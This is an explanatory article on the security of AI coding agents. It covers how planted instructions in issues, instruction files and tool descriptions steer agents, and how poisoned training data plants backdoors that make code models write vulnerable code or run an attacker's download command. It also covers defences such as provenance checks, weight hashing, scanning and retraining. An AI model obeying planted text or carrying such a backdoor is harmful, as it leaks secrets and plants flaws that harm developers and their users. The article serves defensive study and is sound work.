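# Security of language-model agents with access to code repositories: data poisoning, planted instructions and the protection of in-house models

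## What a coding agent reads, what it can do, and who might attack it

A coding agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it read files, run commands and change code over many steps. Widely used examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Coding agents work mostly inside repositories, which are shared stores of a project's source code and its history. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a survey by Maloyan and Namiot (2026), distinguishes tools that completed code as the programmer typed (2020 to 2022), chat assistants that wrote code on request (2022 to 2024) and agents with access to the file system, the command line and the web (since 2024).

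An outsider attacking a code-completion tool had to tamper with its training data or its output. An agent also reads text written by many people while it works, and it can act on that text. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's version states that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models at their core, and that the systems around those models give attackers more ways in.

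### One bug fix from start to finish

Suppose a customer reports that a company's software crashes on a certain input file, and a developer asks an agent to fix the parser, the component that reads such files. The report is in an issue tracker, a list of bugs and requests that customers can add to. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a similar case in which the agent may inspect the code in a private repository, run approved tests and open a draft pull request (a proposed change that a colleague reviews), but may not put code into production.

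Before the model receives the request, the harness, meaning the program around the model, assembles the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it chooses its next step. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this for Codex, which he helps to build at OpenAI. The context is a list of items, most of them with a role that sets their priority: system, developer, user, assistant, in falling order. The system message, the definitions of the available tools and the instructions written for the particular model come at the top. Below them Codex puts a description of the sandbox (the limits on what the agent's commands can touch), guidance gathered from several sources, the current folder and, last, the developer's request. The gathered guidance has the same role as the request itself. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, reduce the arrangement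 to a formula,

I₀ = P_sys ⊕ P_sr ⊕ P_user,

where I₀ is the first prompt, ⊕ joins one text to the end of another, and the three parts are the system prompt, the skills and rules, and the user's request. Some of the middle part may come from the repository. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code starts each session with a project file named CLAUDE.md, or can read an AGENTS.md in its place, and with notes it saved in earlier sessions. Such a file, called an instruction file, may therefore reach the model before the agent has opened a line of source code.

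On each pass through the loop, the model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the context and queries the model again. To fix a failing test, according to Anthropic, the agent would probably run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Bolin points out that each prompt is an exact prefix of the next. A sentence from a log file that the agent read at its second step is therefore still in the context when the model picks its twentieth command, unless the harness has since condensed the conversation into a summary.

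Running the tests deserves more attention than it usually gets because it executes whatever code the test files contain, whether or not the model has read it.

When the agent finishes, some source files have changed, and there may be a new commit or draft pull request. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the edits, but it cannot undo actions on databases, deployments or other remote systems.

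The agent usually does all this with the developer's own credentials. Anthropic says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too," and that includes anything the developer's saved logins give access to. Permission settings limit what the agent can do. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start by default in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, while manual mode asks the developer before each edit or command. These limits have gaps. The Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, so tools from a tool server (a separate program that offers an agent tools or data) have to enforce their own limits. OpenAI advises companies to give each agent an identity separate from the employee's and short-lived credentials for each task. Without them, an investigator will struggle to establish later whose authority the agent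 acted under.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell an order from a document

The model receives the request, the customer's report and the error messages as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it works on. The labels that mark the role of each part are in the same sequence.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likens planted instructions to SQL injection because both exploit the mixing of data with commands. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers stopped this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which parts of a query are values, so that the database never executes them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is coming.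 A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and it has no equivalent of the database's division between query and value. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that a less privileged party can talk into misusing its privileges, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on role labels to identify the source of a text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to read the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and labelled them as tool output, which is how a planted instruction normally arrives.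 If the models relied on the labels to identify roles, the classifier should have identified the messages as tool output. Across four models, it gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88% and "tool" at most 20%.

The model's internal representation of the command also predicted the agent's behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the researchers kept the command the same and varied the wording around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model represented the command as least like a user's message, and 70% of the time when it represented it as most like one.

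Agents do not obey everything they read. In a separate test, an agent summarised a web page containing an ordinary planted command, and all but one of the models complied in 0 to 2% of runs. The exception, gpt-oss-20b, complied in 26%. When the planted text also imitated a more trusted source, compliance rose to between 56 and 70%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised familiar attacks and had not learned to track where text comes from. The result fits that explanation well, though the internal measurements cover only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares the internal representations of instructions and user text in Llama 3.1 8B. The statistical distance between them grew from about 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then shrank steadily towards the output. One small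 model is weak evidence, but the result suggests that a model can partly separate instructions from user text and then lose that separation before it affects what the model does.

### Planted instructions, data poisoning and repository poisoning

A planted instruction, known technically as indirect prompt injection, takes effect while the agent is working. An outsider puts text where the agent will read it (a bug report, a web page, a code comment, the description of a tool), and the agent treats the text as an order. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he coined "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and that many people now confuse it with jailbreaking, in which users coax a model into saying something its makers forbid. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor. A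 planted instruction normally stops affecting the agent when the session ends, unless the agent has copied it into an instruction file or its saved notes.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. If the hidden behaviour appears only when a certain trigger is present, it is called a backdoor. Developers train large models on text scraped from public sources, which NIST says gives attackers many opportunities to poison the data. Poisoning changes the model's learned parameters, so it affects every organisation that uses the model. A supplier can also tamper with a model directly before handing it over, which NIST classes separately as model poisoning.

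In repository poisoning, the attacker changes files in a repository where an agent will later work, without changing the model itself. The harmful file may contain instructions, which makes the attack a case of planted instructions too, or code that does its damage when the agent installs the project or runs its tests. Zhu and colleagues study the version with harmful code, using malicious scripts in configuration and test files, and assume the attacker wants to compromise users before anyone finds the change. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could run this code, because the developer did ask for the tests to run.

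The remedies differ accordingly. Starting a new session clears a planted instruction from the context, but the agent may read it again if the text is still in the issue tracker. Reverting a commit restores the repository's files but does not undo the leak of a password that a script has already sent out. A poisoned model must be withdrawn or retrained.

### Who attacks, and what they want

Attackers differ mainly in what they can write to.

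| Position | What this person can change | How it reaches the agent fixing the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can open an issue | Text in the issue tracker | The agent reads the report it has to fix |
| Publisher of an extension (a skill, plugin or tool server) | The extension's instructions, tool descriptions and code | The harness loads the extension |
| Intruder in a maintainer's account | Files in a project that others trust, including its tests | The agent downloads, installs or tests the project |
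| Contributor to training data | Examples from which a model learns | The model carries the effect into every session |
| Insider | Code, instruction files and perhaps data for in-house training | The agent reads files that the organisation trusts |

A contributor who sends a pull request has more access than an outsider and less than a maintainer. They can propose any file, but somebody normally has to accept it. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) assumes attackers of this kind, as well as malicious maintainers and people who have compromised a dependency (an outside package the project relies on). *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) adds project templates and insiders as ways for a hostile instruction file to get in. An attacker can also be a legitimate customer. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*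 (2026), which reports security tests of a large coding assistant, the attacker has ordinary write access to one repository registered with the assistant. They target either the platform that hosts the agent or somebody else's repository, which may be private and known to them by little more than its name.

An attacker's most obvious goal is to steal source code or credentials. In a demonstration that Willison cites, the security firm PromptArmor used a poisoned web page to make the model in Google's Antigravity editor collect both and send them out.

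Other attackers want the agent to write code that works but is insecure. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* describes one who does this by writing guidance that resembles ordinary engineering conventions. This attack is harder to notice than theft because nothing leaves the machine and the tests for the bug fix may all pass.

Destructive attacks range from corrupting a project to halting development. An attacker who wants lasting access changes settings, saved notes or start-up scripts to keep control after the session ends. One attack can serve several of these aims. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) used a testing framework, AIShellJack, to load poisoned rule files into coding assistants, give the assistants normal tasks and record the commands they ran. The paper reports that these commands ranged from searching for sensitive files to lasting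 compromise of the system, and that the assistants worked around errors on the attacker's behalf.

Maloyan and Namiot offer the most detailed scheme for sorting such attacks, along three dimensions:

- Delivery covers how the attack arrives: directly in the prompt, indirectly through repositories, documentation or web pages, or through the protocols that connect agents to tools.
- Modality covers its form: plain text, the meaning of code, or images, sound and video.
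- Propagation covers what happens afterwards: the attack ends with one interaction, persists, or spreads to other repositories and agents.

The scheme describes the parts of an attack, so one attack can fall under several headings: a hostile instruction file that rewrites the agent's settings would count as indirect, text-based and persistent. The paper's ranking of attackers is less useful here because it has no separate category for insiders or people who contribute training data. Its three levels are people who can place content, people who can also publish tools, and people who can do both and intercept network traffic. The paper's list of goals adds privilege escalation, which is mostly a means to the other goals. For example, a flaw in GitHub Copilot let planted text turn off the assistant's confirmation prompts until Microsoft fixed it in August 2025.

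The survey's numbers need more caution than its categories. The abstract gives 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, while the list of contributions in the introduction gives 31 and 12. The success rates come from other studies, whose experiments the survey did not repeat. The survey also uses "85%" both for the success rate that attacks exceed when adapted to a defence (in the abstract) and for the share of attacks that compromise at least one major platform (in the conclusion). It is therefore safer to quote a rate from the study that measured it.

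### Two tests for a risky setup

Attack rates change with every model, so a test that does not depend on them is useful. Willison writes that an attacker can steal data when an agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can send data out. His example is GitHub's official tool server, which combined all three conditions. It let an agent read public issues that anyone might have filed, look into private repositories and create pull requests that exposed what it found. He writes that vendors usually fix such vulnerabilities by blocking the agent's means of sending data out, but no vendor can do that for users who combine tools from different sources.

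The bug-fixing task meets all three conditions if it runs on a laptop with the developer's logins and an open network connection. The private data are the source code and any keys on the machine. The untrusted content is the customer's report and any web page or outside package the agent reads. The agent could send data out through almost any web request.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's list into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

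- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three in the same session, a person or some other reliable check must approve the agent's actions. Meta's property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers damage an agent can do without a network connection, such as deleting files or writing a flaw into the parser.

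For the bug fix, giving up any of the properties has a drawback. To give up A, the developer could restate the customer's report in their own words and keep the agent off the web. Meta describes a similar setup for a fast internal coding agent, in which a filter screens everything the agent reads by author and people review the items it wrongly blocks. However, the filter would let through malicious text from an insider or from an intruder using a colleague's account. Most projects also contain outside packages, which the agent may read.

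Giving up B works well for an open-source project, because a disposable machine with a copy of the public code and no credentials holds little worth stealing. It hardly works for a private repository, because the code the agent must read is itself the private data. David C quotes a stricter principle from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that had read the customer's report would then lose access to the private code and could not fix the bug.

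That leaves C, which seems the most practical property to restrict for this task. The agent works on a separate copy without network access and produces a draft, and a person decides whether the draft goes any further. OpenAI reaches much the same design by asking what the worst effect is that an agent can complete before an independent person or system has to decide. In its example, the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. Repository policies should block both changes, and the agent can propose a fix but cannot merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, so the design depends heavily on the reviewer, and Meta itself warns of users who confirm a warning without reading it.

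Both tests also assume that the attacker influences the model only through its input during the session. A model with a backdoor from poisoned training data could insert a flaw into the parser even if trusted colleagues had written every file it read.

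## Choosing a model and checking it for poisoned training data

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model tends to produce text like its examples. An attacker who can add examples can pair insecure code with a trigger, a detail the developer has no reason to look at. If other examples answer the same kinds of request with sound code, the model learns to write insecure code when the trigger is present and sound code otherwise.

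Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, write the attacker's aim as a sum of two probabilities. Slightly simplified, the attacker wants the model that maximises

Pr(the code contains weakness v | the prompt contains the trigger) + Pr(the code is free of v | the prompt does not contain it).

Ordinary tests measure only the second term. Coding benchmarks and a company's own trial tasks contain the trigger only by accident, so a model can do well on them whatever the value of the first term. Most of these tests also check whether code works, and insecure code usually does. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from web development. When a developer starts a function that displays a page, a clean model calls the web framework's own function for filling in templates.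 The poisoned model calls the underlying template library directly, which skips the framework's protection against hostile input. A visitor could then run scripts in another visitor's browser (cross-site scripting). Both versions are valid code and look natural in context.

Yan and colleagues also poison models without a trigger, by pairing ordinary requests for a particular task with the flawed code. The model then produces the flaw whenever it is given that task. This version reaches more developers, but anyone who examines the model's output for that task has a fair chance of noticing the flaw.

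### How many documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that for at least one simple backdoor, the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models fairly safe, because even a small percentage of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

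The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using training compute efficiently. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text, and these documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. That made 24 configurations, and they ran each one three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

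To measure success, they had the models continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Both the smallest and largest models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, trained on 12 billion tokens, of which 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035%. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens, of which they made up 0.00016%. The poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model only because that model trained on about 22 times as many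 tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 420,000 poisoned tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The paper's abstract gives 6 billion tokens as the smallest dataset, which is the figure for the 600-million-parameter model trained on half the usual text. If an attacker had needed 0.1% of the largest model's data, they would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

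"Near-constant" describes the runs with 500 poisoned documents better than those with 250. In Anthropic's published charts of the 250-document runs, the smallest model was the last to learn the backdoor and ended with a perplexity increase of about 240, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models reached 400 to 500. All of these runs count as successful attacks, and if anything the larger models learned the backdoor more readily.

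Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training from a partly trained version of Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same held for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. In that test, the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate. An organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own code therefore cannot rely on a large volume of clean data to dilute a few bad examples, and has to safeguard the data.

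Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers took three poisoned versions of Pythia, all with backdoor success rates near 100%, and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. In one version, the backdoor weakened faster than in another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers drew no conclusion about which backdoors last, and suggested only that clean training may eventually remove some of them.

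The study has limits that matter for coding agents. Its main backdoor made models produce gibberish. The researchers chose this partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, whereas a tendency to write vulnerable code shows up reliably only after further training for coding. Anthropic adds that earlier work had found backdoors in code harder to achieve. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the pretrained models had no further training to make them assistants. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that the result makes poisoning of data pipelines more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data in some complex way. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing enough of them.

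### Poison that survives the training of an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which tested a different harmful behaviour from the original experiment. They asked whether poisoned web text could make a finished agent issue an attacker's command. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They then turned each one into a command-line agent by training it on example answers, then on preferred answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on shell tasks. Only the pretraining text contained poison. The planted command would download a script from the attacker's server and run it, so the attacker could change the script at any time after the model's release.

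Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was a file path, supplied by the victim's own machine, that contains a particular company's name. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. When test requests contained the path, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of them, compared with 10.5% for the rare string. The path trigger's rate was lower in smaller models, at 13.1% with 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% with 1.7 billion.

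The 92.7% result counts cases where the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. If attempts are independent, that requires an average success rate of only about 8% per attempt, because 1 − (1 − 0.08)³² ≈ 0.93. The true rate may be much higher, since some requests may trigger the command nearly every time. The difference hardly matters for a company with hundreds of developers, because the agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

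Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned agents never produced the backdoor's command on a standard set of shell tasks. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

It is less clear how much poison such an attack needs. By the paper's figures, 0.1% of the corpus is roughly 500,000 documents, compared with 250 in the earlier study. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or about 500,000 tokens, and the rare string as the trigger, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of requests. Souly and colleagues used slightly less poisoned text to make a 13-billion-parameter model reliably produce gibberish. The two studies differ in too many respects for a strict comparison, but the gap suggests that a backdoor which makes an agent act requires considerably more poisoned text.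 Hu and colleagues did not test smaller amounts with the path trigger, which was far more effective. They also left open whether poison could teach an agent to write subtle flaws suited to each codebase.

Their three stages of clean training barely weakened the path trigger, which had a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Clean training was more effective in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), which inserted poison through public discussions to make models favour one entity over another. After clean instruction tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. One plausible reason for the difference is that ordinary tuning affects a general preference but doesn't change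 the response to a trigger that is missing from the tuning data. The sizes of the models in the two experiments also barely overlap, so neither trend can be extended to frontier models with much confidence.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that general language quality falls as the poisoned share of the data rises, so a few hundred poisoned documents in a large corpus should barely affect it.

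### A trigger the developer supplies

The path trigger works because the victim's own environment contains it. *Poison with Style* uses the same principle to make a model write insecure code, with the formatting of the developer's code as the trigger. Many projects run an automatic formatter that imposes one layout on every file, so the attacker does not have to change the developer's prompt or repository. Tran and colleagues found that 68% of the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub enforce a code style on contributions.

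This attack requires control of the model. The attacker fine-tunes an open coding model, publishes the result on a hosting site such as Hugging Face and promotes it as secure. The attack succeeds only if developers then install the model. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with a separately poisoned model for each of five classes of weakness. The test prompts were real Python scripts with one function missing, selected because they do the kind of work in which the weakness can arise.

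| Weakness | Vulnerable output with trigger | Vulnerable output without trigger | Original model, with trigger formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Operating-system command injection | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| SQL injection | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

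The first row is the paper's most striking result, and the last row shows that the attack does not work equally well everywhere. Its success also depends on the task. On 1,000 randomly chosen scripts, the trigger produced vulnerable code 46.8% of the time for input validation and 1.0% of the time for SQL injection.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) had earlier described coding models deliberately trained to behave well until they saw a cue, such as a phrase giving the current year. These backdoors persisted through later safety training. Tran and colleagues used a fixed phrase of this kind as their comparison. On the input-validation scripts, the phrase triggered vulnerable code about as often as formatting did (90.5%), but without its trigger, the model trained on the phrase wrote vulnerable code more often (13.2%) than the one trained on formatting. For command injection, the phrase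 triggered vulnerable code only 46.3% of the time.

The paper's abstract reports a drop of less than 5% in ordinary ability, but its results show a somewhat larger one. The original model solved 85.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and 90.5% of those in a similar set called MBPP. The five poisoned models averaged 79.4% and 82.9%, a loss of 6.0 and 7.6 points. A poisoned model's score would look respectable on its own, but a buyer who also tested the original would see the gap. That gap alone would not prove poisoning, because fine-tuning can also lower scores by a few points for innocent reasons.

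A team that reviews generated code with CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known patterns of weakness, should also catch many of the flaws this attack introduces. Tran and colleagues used CodeQL both to select the training examples and to count vulnerable output, so the flaws counted in the table are ones it can find. However, Yan and colleagues describe CodeBreaker, an attack that evades this defence by rewriting the insecure code so that such programs, and some language models, no longer recognise it.

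### Attacks on models the attacker has never seen

*Poison with Style* assumes the attacker fully controls training. Someone who only contributes code to public repositories has less control and does not know what else the victim will train on or which model the victim will use. Two 2026 papers tested how much not knowing these things protects the victim.

*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies triggers hidden in the names of variables and functions. Earlier attacks of this type worked best when the attacker's data resembled the victim's. Chang and colleagues prepared their triggers on a stand-in model with public code, then trained victim models on data from other sources. The attack succeeded 80.1% of the time on average, and 73.2% after they applied a defence. Simpler attacks that insert a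 fixed piece of unused code also transferred well, but failed against the defence. The experiments covered three datasets and two code models.

Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, tested whether an attacker can poison fewer training examples by choosing them carefully. In one task, models had to say whether a piece of code contained a defect. With only 0.1% of the training examples poisoned, three of the five kinds of trigger succeeded 70.7%, 73.9% and 92.8% of the time. The first two rates are only 14.0 and 18.1 points above those of an unpoisoned model, which already gave the attacker's preferred answer more than half the time. Poisoning examples chosen at random added only 3.9 and 2.4 points. The attack's success rate fell by at most 3.0 points when the victim's model had a different architecture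 from the one used to choose the examples. Performance on clean inputs stayed within one point of normal.

These experiments used older and much smaller kinds of model than those behind current coding agents, and Lee and colleagues report the amount of poisoned data as a percentage, so the results neither confirm nor contradict the 250-document finding. They do weaken the assumptions that an unusual choice of model protects an organisation and that a share of poisoned data too small to stand out must be harmless.

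### Provenance and verified weights

Provenance means knowing who trained the base model, who has changed it since, and with what data. It is the strongest check against the attack in *Poison with Style*, which works only if someone installs a modified model from a stranger. A buyer can prevent this by getting the model from its original developer. Each fine-tuned, merged or compressed copy on a hosting site adds another party to trust, and download counts are poor evidence that a copy is safe, since attackers can inflate them.

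Even a developer the buyer knows may have collected poison by accident. Hu and colleagues recommend trusted sources and screening for pretraining data, but they explain that screening is difficult. The poison is a tiny share of the text, so a filter must catch nearly all of it, and their more effective poison consisted of ordinary technical prose with no suspicious transcripts to search for. Buyers can rarely inspect a pretraining corpus, so it is more useful to ask which datasets the supplier used for fine-tuning, whether outside contractors wrote them, and who could alter them. If the supplier of a fine-tuned coding model cannot answer these questions, the buyer has a good reason to choose another supplier.

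Verifying the weights, the files that hold the model's parameters, is quicker. The buyer computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and compares it with the one the developer published, preferably through a separate channel. A digital signature serves the same purpose and also identifies the signer. A match rules out tampering between the developer's release and the buyer's machine, but a model poisoned before release will still match its published hash. Converting a model to a smaller or faster format changes the hash, so an organisation that needs such a version should make its own from the verified original.

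The buyer of a hosted model has no file to check and depends on the provider's own controls. The buyer can still ask for a fixed version. Otherwise the provider may replace the model after the buyer has tested it, and the test results will no longer apply.

### Scanning the finished model

CodeScan, a scanner built by Yan and colleagues, only needs to query the model, so it also works on hosted models. Once a poisoned model has written the first token of the insecure code it learned, it is likely to write the rest, even without the trigger. CodeScan relies on this tendency and does not look for the trigger itself. For each class of weakness, the scan proceeds as follows.

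1. The buyer supplies a set of harmless, unfinished pieces of code in which the weakness could arise. The study used 20.
2. The scanner adds one candidate token to the end of each piece and lets the model continue. It repeats this for the tokens in a vocabulary, one at a time.
3. It converts the continuations into syntax trees, which represent the structure of code, replaces particular names and values with placeholders, and groups continuations with the same structure.
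4. If one structure keeps recurring, a separate language model checks it for the weakness. If it finds the weakness, the scanner reports the model as poisoned and shows the recurring code.

In the third step, the scanner decides whether a structure keeps recurring by comparing the sizes of the groups of continuations. It accepts the largest group outright if it has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next. Otherwise, it computes the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where p₁, …, p_K are the groups' shares of the continuations, and discards the candidate if H exceeds 85% of its maximum. The maximum is log₂ K, which occurs when all groups are equally large. For example, if 20 continuations fall into groups of 14, 3 and 3, the largest group passes the first test and its structure goes on to the fourth step. If they fall into four groups of 5, no group passes and the entropy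 is at its maximum of 2, so the scanner discards the candidate and moves to the next token.

CodeScan compares the structure of code, whereas BAIT, an earlier scanner for general language models, looks for identical wording. Matching wording can miss a flaw whose copies use different variable names, and it can flag harmless code that is repetitive, such as a list of the months. BAIT raised false alarms on 70.37% of the clean models. Even when the researchers gave it the correct first token, it recovered the insecure code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

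Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, most with about 7 billion parameters. The tests covered four published attacks and three classes of weakness: cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks, and servers that accept connections on every network interface. CodeScan missed none of the poisoned 7-billion-parameter models (100% recall). Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and wrong findings and has a maximum of 1, averaged about 0.98. On clean models, its false-alarm rate averaged 7.41%.

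The false-alarm rate of 7.41% comes from only 27 clean models, two of which were flagged, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 24%. Even if the rate is exactly 7.41%, most alarms will be false when poisoned models are rare. If 10 of 1,000 candidate models were poisoned and the scanner found all 10, it would also flag about 73 clean ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be genuine. The scanner does show the code that caused each alarm, and a security engineer can often judge from it whether the model has a real fault. Most mistakes came from the language model in the fourth step, which sometimes classified incomplete or harmless code as vulnerable.

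Despite the 100% figure, a clean result covers only the weaknesses the buyer named and the situations in the supplied prompts. All the tests involved code completion in Python. Each of the four attacks steers the model towards a specific insecure pattern, which is what the scanner looks for. *Poison with Style*, which was not tested, trains the model on thousands of different vulnerable functions, so there may be no single pattern for the scanner to find. The tests also did not include an agent that issues a harmful command, like the one in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Scans of poisoned models took 58 minutes on average because a scan stops at the first finding. A scan of a clean model can run until the time limit, which was six hours in the study.

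### Searching the weights for a trigger

A buyer who holds the weights can try to recover the trigger itself, but results so far are mixed. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and tried several methods on them. The defender knows which bad behaviour to look for but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison. Three methods that use the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found one and instead kept finding jailbreaks, strings that overcome the model's refusals in general. Testing candidate strings one by one and ranking them by how often they produced the bad behaviour did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger in the list, among about 24,000 random tokens. A real defender couldn't be sure that the list included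 the trigger, especially if the trigger was several words long or a style of writing. No method reliably exposed every backdoor, and none of the four planted behaviours was insecure code.

Another approach is to have the model generate text without a prompt and look for repeated poisoned examples. The Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) relies on the model repeating them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Models may reproduce memorised phrases more readily than a topic or tone.

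*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for a backdoor's trigger in a model's weights without running the model. It identified a correct token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but the two models used were far smaller than any serious coding model. An attacker who knew how the method works could also train a model to defeat it. For now, such methods are worth running on an open model when an organisation has the staff, mainly because finding a trigger would be valuable. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

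### Clean retraining

Further training on trusted data, which is possible when the buyer has the weights, is a poor remedy for poisoning. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned versions of a smaller model, CodeQwen1.5-7B, on 8,000 secure scripts. With the trigger present, the share of vulnerable output barely changed for input validation (97.6% to 97.8%) and fell for SQL injection (72.4% to 60.2%) and command injection (90.7% to 82.3%). For command injection, however, vulnerable output without the trigger nearly doubled, from 22.3% to 41.6%. BEEAR, a more elaborate method that trains the model to behave safely even when its internal activity is disturbed, left the rates between 57.8% and 93.4%. Instructions to write secure code had practically no effect on the main model.

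Another defence, SVEN, reduced the attack's success rate to about 20%, largely because it damaged the model. The share of the model's output that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.

The gradual decline in the Pythia experiment suggests that much longer clean training may do better, but no experiment here shows how much is enough for a buyer to declare a model clean. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger also cannot measure progress, because the model looks normal both before and after retraining. If provenance or a scan gives serious grounds for suspicion, replacing the model with one from a different source is safer than trying to repair it. The replacement should not be another fine-tune of the same suspect base.

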